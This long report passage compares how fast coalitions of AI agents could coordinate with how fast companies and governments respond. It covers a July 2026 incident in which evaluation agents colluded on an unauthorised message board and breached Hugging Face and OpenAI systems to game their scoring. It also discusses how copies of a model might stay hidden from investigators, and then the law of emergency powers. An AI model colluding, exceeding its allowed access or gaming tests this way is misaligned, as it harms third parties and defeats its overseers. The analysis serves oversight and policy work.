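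Word counts also don't measure how good the reasoning is, since a model may repeat itself for thousands of tokens and a minister may end a debate with one sentence. The safest conclusion is that a coalition can consider many more objections than people can in the same time, if its members can think of them. In the 30 hours the company and the two governments take to agree on a shutdown, the runaway agents could complete 216 rounds of eight minutes and twenty seconds each.

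### How large the advantage could become

Future systems could be faster still. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, illustrates AI's speed advantage with a slow-motion video of people on a railway platform, who barely seem to move. He asks his audience to imagine AI systems all over the world acting for a year while people look that slow to them. He found this more persuasive than describing one way in which AI could defeat humanity, because listeners usually think of a way to prevent that particular disaster and then stop worrying. The strongest part of the case for speed is that an opponent with far more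 time to think can look for another plan whenever people block the last one.

Critch puts the difference in speed at ten million times. This is a billion, the number of times a transistor can switch in a second, divided by a hundred, roughly the number of times a brain cell can fire in a second. The speed of these components differs from the speed of thinking, because a model needs a long chain of operations to produce each token and a brain does a great deal in parallel. The fastest service in the table writes about 225 times as fast as a person speaks and about 140 times as fast as a person reads, so the measured advantage is closer to a hundred times than ten million.

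Even a hundredfold speed advantage would give the runaway agents the equivalent of 300 days of thinking time in the 72 hours that people have to stop them. At much higher speeds, as Bostrom noted, communication delays would become a burden. To a mind a million times faster than ours, the 200 milliseconds a message takes to reach the far side of the Earth and return would seem like more than two days.

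### Where execution is fast and where it is slow

Thinking faster shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking, a limit known in computing as Amdahl's law. Cells still take time to grow, and lorries still have to drive to the port. Machines also cannot simply speed up to match the software that controls them, because a drone flying a hundred times faster would have ten thousand times the kinetic energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore expects AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, with smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

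| Action | Main limit | Typical or recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a trillion-parameter model over a fast link | Network capacity | about 13 minutes |
| The Slammer worm reaching most vulnerable computers, 2003 | Network capacity | 10 minutes |
| Knight Capital's faulty trading software losing over $400 million, 2012 | People finding the fault | 45 minutes |
| Growing bacteria in a laboratory | Cell division | about a day |
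| Shipping a container from Shanghai to Rotterdam | Speed of the ship | a month or more |
| Building an advanced chip factory | Construction and equipment | several years |

Fast decisions are most dangerous in software and finance, because a computer can both make the decision and carry it out. The copying time in the table assumes one byte per parameter and a link that carries ten gigabits a second. A copied model still needs specialised chips to run on, and the agents can't build more quickly, so they would have to rent, steal or share existing ones.

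Human partners are slow too. A supplier who wants to see a contract will read it at 240 words a minute, and a bank may hold a suspicious payment overnight. But a coalition could negotiate with thousands of suppliers at once and drop the slow ones. It could also hire people to do physical work, so its lack of hands is less of an obstacle than it seems.

Physical delays slow both sides, which makes them a weaker defence. In the shutdown example, people take 66 hours to begin carrying out their response and another 12 to finish it. If the agents deliberate for one round and their next move also takes 12 hours to carry out, they will finish almost 66 hours before the people do. If both sides need 30 days for the physical work, the same lead is only about 9% of that time. People also have more chances to notice a long project, such as building a factory. The speed advantage is therefore greatest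 when the physical work is quick, or when the agents can do the slow work before anyone becomes suspicious.

### Would copies of one model act as one?

The estimates so far assume a unified coalition, and the most plausible candidates are copies of a single model. The copies share weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to a given text. But each copy has a different context, the text it is working from, including its instructions and what it has found out since it started.

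If the weights determine a model's goals, all its copies have the same goals and don't need to bargain over them. They may not even need to communicate. Raft's servers stay identical because they process the same commands in the same order, with no randomness. Two copies of a model would likewise give the same answer if they had the same context and chose their words without randomness.

Copies may also find it easier to cooperate because each can predict the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A player who is sure that the other will make the same choice can expect only mutual cooperation or mutual betrayal, and mutual cooperation is better. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since neither player's choice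 causes the other's.

The main argument against unity is that copies with the same weights can have opposed goals. If a model is trained to serve whoever instructs it, a copy working for a buyer will push for a lower price than a copy working for a seller. A goal such as finishing one's own task also refers to a different task for each copy, so copies that share this goal can still compete.

Copies with the same goals may still disagree about what to do. One may have seen signs that investigators are watching, while another thinks it is safe to continue. They could settle this by sharing everything they have found, but each would then have to read what all the others had read, which would remove much of the benefit of dividing the work.

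Disagreement over facts might take a few more rounds to resolve, but a conflict of interest could last much longer. In Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition, each side holds out because it expects the other to give in, so talking faster would not shorten the delay. Two groups of agents in that position could delay a decision for as many days as two political parties.

Members would also need to know which messages to trust. A message that appears to come from a fellow copy could come from an investigator or from a copy with different instructions. A signature can verify that the sender holds a particular key, but not what the sender intends. If investigators secretly controlled more than a third of the members, Castro and Liskov's protocol would no longer guarantee agreement.

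Castro and Liskov's protocol also assumes that members fail independently, so they recommend giving each one different software and a different administrator. Copies of one model are nearly the opposite of independent, because an input that turns one copy against the plan may turn all of them at once. Using several models would help only partly. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a commentary on their paper, points out that programmers working separately often make similar mistakes.

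Similarity also makes deliberation less useful. If ten independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing a flaw in a plan, the chance that all of them miss it is about one in a thousand, but for ten copies that think exactly alike, that chance is still 50%. A coalition of copies may therefore agree very quickly on a bad plan.

A coalition that has to stay hidden needs more unity than one that only has to decide. A majority is enough to pass a proposal in Raft, but a single copy can reveal it to people. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of doing so, a coalition of 100 has about a 37% chance of keeping its secret, and a coalition of 1,000 has almost no chance. If the copies are so alike that either all of them reveal the proposal or none do, a coalition of any size has a 99% chance of keeping it secret.

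## How fast have groups of AI agents acted, and how fast did people respond?

In theory, AI agents on different continents could agree on a prepared proposal in less than a second. In experiments, groups of agents have often taken many rounds to agree or have failed to agree. But when hundreds of agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, they organised themselves within hours, and the company running them took ten days to notice.

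### Agreement in experiments

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents on a very simple task. The agents had to settle on a number by making proposals in rounds, and none was trying to sabotage the group. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, and many of the others ran out of time. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. The choice of model mattered more than group size, since the larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%.

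Suspicion also did harm in runs with no traitors. When the prompt warned the larger model's agents that there might be traitors, their success rate was 59.1%, compared with 75.4% without the warning, and they took about twice as long to agree. A coalition that feared infiltrators could therefore lose time even if it had none.

Agents with conflicting incentives agreed even less often. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), groups of 36 agents running open-source models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%. People in similar experiments succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions. Part of the difference comes from one network layout, in which agents never reached consensus when they could not communicate.

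Agents can also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) started with 100 groups of people who had discussed a Wason task, a logic puzzle about how to test a rule, and replaced each person with an agent that began with that person's answer. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how they were scored, partly because about a fifth of the people never posted anything. In a comparison of 98 groups, the agents reached full consensus more often than the people did, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. When Shao changed the puzzle so that the models could not rely on a memorised answer, the groups in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

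### Coordination without conversation

In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) studied groups whose members could not talk to one another. In each round of their game, 2 to 17 players each submit a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players then learn whether the total was too high or too low and, in half of the games, by how much. Each game lasts at most 15 rounds.

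If three players are 30 short of the target and each adds 10, they reach it. If each tries to close the whole gap alone, the total ends up 60 too high, and if each then subtracts 60, it ends up 120 too low. The groups of agents also overcorrected, but by less. On average, they corrected about 139% of an error in one round, while human groups corrected about 77%. At these rates, a human group that starts 100 too low would be 23 too low after one round, then 5, then 1. A group of agents would be 39 too high, then 15 too low, then 6 too high.

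When players knew the size of the error, small human groups needed 4.3 rounds on average, and small groups of copies of one model needed 5.0 to 11.3. In groups of 10 to 17, people needed 11.1 rounds, and the models needed from 11.6 to the maximum of 15. Some people in the larger groups, but no models, kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. When the feedback gave only the direction of the error, agents were sometimes faster than people. In groups of four to seven, DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning took 7.6 rounds and people took 10.8.

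These results are measured in rounds, and a round can be much shorter for agents than for people. Poor coordination therefore reduces the agents' speed advantage but doesn't necessarily remove it. For example, if agents take ten seconds per round and people take a minute, agents that need all 15 rounds will finish in two and a half minutes, before people have completed their third round.

### When teamwork helps

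*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The study tested 260 combinations of model, organisation and task, and gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table shows how much extra work each kind of team needed and how its success rate compared with a single agent's on two of the tasks.

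| Organisation | Extra work | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work separately and someone merges the results | 58% | +57% | −70% |
| Agents debate as equals | 263% | +75% | −42% |
| A coordinator directs the agents | 285% | +81% | −50% |
| A coordinator directs them, and they also talk to one another | 515% | +73% | −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can look into different sources at the same time, but in the Minecraft tasks each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft a wall in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

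Kim and colleagues found that mistakes spread further when nobody checked them. By a measure based on records of the agents' work, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that teams of AI agents often perform only slightly better than single agents. They collected more than 1,600 records of teams built with seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises these in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

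These experiments probably understate what a hostile coalition could do. Most used models that were weak or old by the summer of 2026. Kim and colleagues also made each team divide a fixed budget, whereas a coalition of runaway agents might gain computing power with every new member. The finding that teams do best on work they can divide is more likely to remain true, and agents can divide the work of searching computer systems for weaknesses.

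### The agents' clock in July 2026

The attack began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Tens of thousands of agents were running. Each was supposed to work alone, and some had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Some of these agents found one another on an unauthorised message board and began looking for ways to pass anyway. They hoped that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, would have clues about the scoring.

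Most of what the public knows about the agents' side comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

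An agent posted the first message on the main board on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, an average of one every nine seconds. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Some agents soon became informal coordinators. About ten hours after the first message, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed on parts of the work. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues chose at random had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. The coordinator also told some agents to recruit volunteers for risky experiments.

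Early on 11 July, an agent read data on a Hugging Face server. Another agent repeated the result and announced it. Participation in the attack was rising quickly by 6 a.m., and around noon hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. In the afternoon, an agent that had gained further access became one of the new coordinators, who divided the work into "lanes". About 700 agents took part in all.

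The mass switch came about seven hours after the first success. This was slow compared with the theoretical limits, but very fast for hundreds of participants with no appointed leader. Each agent could see that others had made progress and decide for itself to join. They held no vote, so the attack could grow before everyone had agreed.

The timings are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct many of them. They also relied on AI agents for much of the analysis and found that these agents made mistakes. They had little choice, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 52 hours to read one million tokens.

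### How united the agents were

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had different tasks, but many were looking for a general way to pass the evaluation. Some agreed to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. One agent tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, but another pressed it to run the experiment as agreed, and it appears to have gone ahead. The agents acted more like a group with a common goal than one would expect if each copy pursued only its own task.

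The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to block a proposal. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped replying. Another agent announced a countdown, received no veto and replaced the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked the other for taking over.

These rules often failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. Another complained that a group of agents was blocking its work and had "ignored our pause requests". The main coordinator wrote that there were "too many duplicate efforts". Useful habits also took time to spread. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and others began to copy it only many hours after that.

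The agents also had trouble knowing whom to trust. After one of them accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages. They had signed 429 messages by the end of 13 July, but at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

Some agents refused to take part in the attack or objected to it, but they did not stop it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some left after recognising that the others were attacking real systems, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. When one agent suggested e-mailing the owner of a dataset and asked for consent or a veto, another rejected the idea.

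The agents had also misunderstood the scoring. They thought they needed to do more, but the answers they already had would have earned them a pass, so the attack could not improve their scores. As in Shao's experiment, broad agreement among the agents did not mean they were right.

The attack is therefore evidence that agents can converge quickly without being fully united. It is weaker evidence that a coalition could pursue a broad plan for months. The agents had a narrow aim, most were copies of one model trained to be persistent and work with other agents, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test. In later tests, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

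### The people's clock

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives times for the company's response. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that response, so the evidence about it comes mainly from OpenAI. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used an earlier message board and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed both |
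| 27 June | Continued to use the earlier board | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared internal service | OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July, evening | Posted the first message on the main board | |
| 11 July | Switched to Hugging Face in their hundreds | |
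| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stopped at once | |
| 13 July | Turned to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Were gaining access to more of OpenAI's systems | OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
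| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

About ten and a half days passed between the first message on the main board and the alert on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours after the alert. Detection therefore took about 98% of the time between the first message and the start of the shutdown.

The earlier signs suggest that detection was only part of the problem. On 27 June, staff had already linked the alert to agents using a message board, but they did not think it serious enough to stop the evaluation. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Counting from late May, the delay was nearly eight weeks, and much of it was acceptance time.

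On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Three days later, the two companies compared their investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both. Until then, each had held part of the evidence, much like the American agencies before Pearl Harbor.

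People also had some luck. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and activity fell sharply before Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs, but do not know why.

OpenAI took longer to finish its response than to start it. On 19 July, nearly four hours after the alert, agents gained control of a machine in one of its research clusters. Staff had not yet begun stopping the evaluation. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but it then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

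In the runaway-agents example, detection took 20 hours and agreeing on a joint shutdown took 30. In July, detection took far longer, but OpenAI took at most five and a half hours to decide to begin stopping the evaluation. It could decide that quickly because it was stopping its own test on its own computers. It would probably have needed much longer if it had first had to persuade another company or a government.

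OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic because the company made it after learning what had happened. The warning would have helped only if staff had taken it more seriously than the alert in June. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity that triggered it. At their pace in the first three hours, the agents would have posted about 200 messages in 30 minutes.

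### Training pauses and the Medicare case

OpenAI took longer to decide about training than to stop one evaluation. It stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack on 25 July, six days after the alert. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its actions) for two weeks on models intended for release. The announcement came 29 days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, but the pause may have begun earlier.

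OpenAI paused partly in response to Hugging Face and partly because it was worried about the abilities of its next model, Astra. It used the time to strengthen and test the security of its research systems. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These delays gave people more time to act but held up research, and a company racing its competitors may hesitate to accept such delays again.

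The response time for the next pause depends on which incident it is counted from. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and other uses that involved tools. Counted from 20 September, the wider decision took at most five days. But the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, and counting from those would make the delay much longer.

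In another case, AI agents gained access in June to an online portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The government was not informed until September, two to four months later. The dates do not show how much of the delay came from noticing the access and how much from reporting it, but both count as detection time for a government that depends on a company to tell it about an incident.

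## Do emergency powers speed up action, and at what cost?

OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop its own test in July 2026, but a government needs legal authority to switch off somebody else's computers, and even the fastest new laws take days. Emergency powers avoid this delay by letting a government act without the usual procedure once someone with the authority to declare an emergency has done so.

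On the morning of 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, Iran announced that it would withdraw its money from American banks. Within hours, President Carter declared a national emergency and froze about $12 billion in Iranian assets. Congress could not have passed a law before the money left. But presidents have renewed the emergency every year since, so it is still in force almost 47 years later.

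Emergency declarations are common. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, counted at least 137 countries that had one between 1985 and 2014. At least 125 governments declared a state of emergency because of COVID-19, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*.

### Rome, the United States and South Africa

Any system of emergency powers has to settle who can declare an emergency, what the declaration makes lawful, who can review it and when it lapses.

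In the Roman Republic, the Senate could propose that the consuls, the two chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not choose himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. The dictator had vast military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. He had to leave after six months, and nobody could renew his term. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes this system and reports about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom broke the time limit. More than a century after the last of them, Sulla and then Julius Caesar revived the title without the limit.

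In the United States, the president alone decides whether there is a national emergency. Declaring one under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 activates powers in more than a hundred other laws. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it earlier, but since the 1980s this has required a resolution that the president can veto. The act also requires Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months, which it largely failed to do for four decades. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two thirds.

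South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to prolong (Republic of South Africa, 1996). A declaration lapses after 21 days unless a majority of the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months. Every later extension needs the support of 60% of members and a public debate. Courts can strike down the declaration or anything the government does under it. If the government detains people without trial, a court must review each case within ten days. Some rights, including life and human dignity, stay protected throughout.

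In the United States, opponents of an emergency must find the votes to end it, while in South Africa the government must find the votes to extend it. An American president can keep an emergency in force with just over a third of the votes in one chamber. A South African government needs the votes of 240 of the Assembly's 400 members for every extension after the first.

Strict rules on emergency powers can also lead a government to use a different law. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, South Africa declared a national state of disaster under an ordinary act rather than a state of emergency under its constitution. The act let a minister extend the state of disaster by a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and it lasted just over two years.

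### Who should decide that there is an emergency?

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt thought that rules like South Africa's could not work when they mattered most. In *Political Theology* (1922) he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. He argued that a rule has to describe the cases it covers, but the worst emergencies are those nobody described beforehand. Somebody therefore has to judge, without a rule to settle the question, that the normal rules no longer fit. This argument is serious for AI because lawmakers would struggle to describe an attack by a kind of system that doesn't exist yet.

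The person who judges first need not also judge last. A legislature or a court can review the decision a week later without having foreseen the emergency. Schmitt's Germany showed what can happen without such review. The day after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, an emergency decree suspended basic rights throughout the country. Schmitt joined the Nazi party that spring, and the decree stayed in force until 1945.

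Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, drew a different conclusion from the German experience. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he argued that democratic procedures are designed for peacetime, and that a democracy that refuses to set them aside in a crisis may not survive it. He wanted this done openly and within the constitution. Whoever declares an emergency should not hold the powers it creates, the powers should end with the crisis, and they should not be used to make permanent changes. Rome met the first condition, but a modern president who declares an emergency usually exercises the powers himself.

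Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the strongest case for trusting the executive in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argued that a president can act quickly and in secret and has the best information, while judges and legislators are slower and know less. They also saw no reason to think that judges and legislators panic less or respect liberty more, so close review would delay emergency measures without improving them. In their view, elections and public opinion would restrain presidents more than legal rules do.

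The case for emergency powers is weakest where it relies on the president's better information. A president knows more than Congress partly because he can withhold what he knows, so his advantage is not fixed. Emergency powers can also impose what Buchanan and Tullock call external costs, because the people harmed have no way to object beforehand.

Ackerman accepted that a president should be able to act at once, but only until the legislature could meet. He allowed one week if it was in session and two if it was not. The emergency would then need a majority vote to continue for two or three months, 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that and 80% from then on. He called this the supermajoritarian escalator. The first example he found in a real constitution was South Africa's, although it has only two steps.

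Suppose 90% of legislators support a state of emergency at the start, and support falls by four percentage points a month. The legislature votes after half a month and then every two months.

| Month of vote | Support | Ackerman's requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | majority | continues |
| 2.5 | 80% | 60% | continues |
| 4.5 | 72% | 70% | continues |
| 6.5 | 64% | 80% | ends |

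If a simple majority were enough every time, the same emergency would last until month 10.5. Ackerman preferred requiring escalating majorities to setting a fixed limit like Poland's, where an emergency can last 90 days and parliament can extend it only once, by 60 days. If the danger outlasts the limit, the government must either leave it unanswered or break the law.

He also expected governments to hide mistakes to win these votes, so he proposed giving opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, along with immediate access to all government documents.

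Critics doubt that any such design will hold. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, opposed talk of setting the Constitution aside in times of peril. The philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued in *State of Exception* that governments now use exceptional measures as a normal way of governing. The Iranian emergency fits this description, though few Americans notice it. Oren Gross, a legal scholar, proposed that officials who must break the law in a crisis should do so openly and then ask the public to forgive them, so that the law itself is not compromised. Ackerman replied that officials who come to see lawbreaking as a virtue may not stop.

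Vermeule's reply to Ackerman is titled *Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2011). The escalator could defeat itself, for example, if frightened legislators repealed it when it first became inconvenient. Putting it in a constitution would reduce this risk, but Ackerman thought an American amendment was a nonstarter and proposed an ordinary statute.

His argument also assumes that the threat is terrorism, which he thought could frighten a Western democracy but not destroy it. He therefore saw emergency powers mainly as a way to reassure people and prevent a second attack. A hostile AI coalition might threaten a state's survival, which strengthens the case for acting quickly but doesn't make the people who hold the powers any more trustworthy.

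### Six hours in Seoul

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. He was in a dispute with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, and he claimed to be protecting the country from anti-state forces. The constitution required him to consult his cabinet first, and the ministers met for about five minutes.

| Local time | What happened |
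|---|---|
| about 22:30 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 23:00 | A military decree bans political activity, including that of the National Assembly |
| shortly before midnight | Soldiers begin to arrive at the Assembly by helicopter |
| 01:01 | All 190 members present vote to end martial law |
| about 04:30 | Yoon announces that he will lift it |

The Assembly could act quickly because Article 77 of the constitution had already set out the procedure. If a majority of all its members ask the president to lift martial law, he must comply. The Assembly has 300 members, so 151 votes were enough, and it did not need the agreement of a second chamber or a court. Members only had to vote yes or no. The opposition had enough seats to win without bargaining, although 18 members of Yoon's party also voted to end martial law.

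The legislators also spent almost no time detecting the threat or accepting that it was real, because Yoon had announced it himself, which AI agents would be very unlikely to do. A legislature could approve a shutdown of data centres as fast as the Koreans voted only if the law already specified what the shutdown would involve.

The rule might not have been enough on its own. Yoon had ordered the army to seize the Assembly and the election commission. Some members climbed the fence to get in, and staff blocked corridors with furniture while soldiers broke windows. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* attributes the outcome to quick public mobilisation, the parliamentary staff and hesitation within the security forces. If the soldiers had arrived half an hour earlier or obeyed more readily, 151 members might never have reached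 the chamber.

South Korea's President Yoon was able to put the whole country under martial law after five minutes of discussion, and his opponents had to act before he could stop them from undoing it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later, on 4 April 2025. Its judgement may deter future presidents, but the court could not have acted quickly enough to protect the Assembly on the night he declared martial law.

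### Deaths, unlawful emergencies and democratic decline

Hardly any research has measured how much time emergency powers save. Most studies look at what happened afterwards, so they show more about the harm such powers do than about the time they save.

Natural disasters offer an indirect test. If emergency powers help a government to rescue people faster, fewer people should die in countries that have them. Researchers compared up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, using only years with a disaster that affected at least one in every thousand inhabitants. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how easily the government could declare an emergency and on what it gained by doing so, such as the power to suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. In simplified form, their model was

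ln(killed) = α + β ln(affected) + γ × emergency powers + other factors

The model controls for the size of the disaster, measured by the logarithm of the number of people affected, and for other factors including income, population and type of government. γ was positive for the powers a government gained in an emergency, meaning that more people died where the constitution gave the government more power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this association. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no clear effect overall.

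The result is hard to interpret because declaring an emergency made no detectable difference. If broad powers slowed rescues, the effect should be strongest when governments are using them. Countries with broad emergency powers may instead tend to have governments that prepare badly for disasters or care less about the victims. The researchers checked whether countries that suffer more disasters write broader powers into their constitutions and found no link. That rules out one form of reverse causation, but differences between governments could still explain the result. The study does not support the idea that broad powers save lives, but it cannot show that they cause deaths.

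Governments also break their own rules on emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali) examined 853 declarations and identified 115, about 13%, as unlawful. Governments were more likely to break the rules after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies did so more often than democracies. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were instead substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher in countries with stronger rule of law. One possible reason is that these countries had stricter procedures but were under the same pressure to act quickly. In both studies, the risk was higher where the constitution was more permissive, so loosening the rules does not seem to make governments follow them.

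The best-known finding on long-term harm comes from Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*. They followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59%. They identified erosion from ratings of democracy by more than 3,000 country experts, as they explained in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). The analysis accounted for factors such as economic development and inequality. There were only 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown, so a change in method can change the result considerably.

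It could not easily account for what leaders wanted. A leader who plans to dismantle a democracy has a reason to declare an emergency, but might dismantle the democracy without one. Suppose researchers observe 1,000 years of government in various democracies. In 200 of those years, the leader wants to become an autocrat, and the yearly chance of democratic erosion is 6%. In the other 800, it is 2%. Would-be autocrats have an emergency in force half of the time and other leaders a tenth of the time, and emergencies have no effect on erosion.

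| | Years with an emergency | Years without one |
|---|---|---|
| Leader wants to become an autocrat | 100 | 100 |
| Other leaders | 80 | 720 |
| Expected cases of erosion | 7.6 | 20.4 |
| Yearly rate of erosion | 4.2% | 2.5% |

In this example, democracies erode about 70% more often under an emergency, close to what Lührmann and Rooney found, even though the emergencies have no effect. A severe crisis could cause both the emergency and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney recognised this problem in 2019, when they compared states of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

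The experience of individual countries suggests that emergencies make some democratic declines worse. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. The government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Some of this might have happened anyway, since Erdoğan had been weakening the courts and the press for years, but he would probably have needed longer without the power to rule by decree. Hungary has been under successive emergencies since 2015, first over migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine. Many other democracies have declared emergencies and ended them without lasting damage.

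### Which powers would reach AI systems?

As of October 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has an emergency law written for AI systems that escape control, so governments would have to use laws written for other purposes.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* listed the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) among the most promising US legal authorities for overseeing frontier AI. The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the government demand information from industry and require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers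 for Tech Oversight* (2023). President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Demanding information is a much weaker power than ordering a shutdown, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found it hard to say whether the president could even require companies to have their models vetted.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions and freeze property after declaring an emergency, as Carter did in 1979. The threat must come largely or entirely from outside the country. The act could cover agents that rent servers abroad, but it is unclear whether it covers agents that stay in an American data centre.

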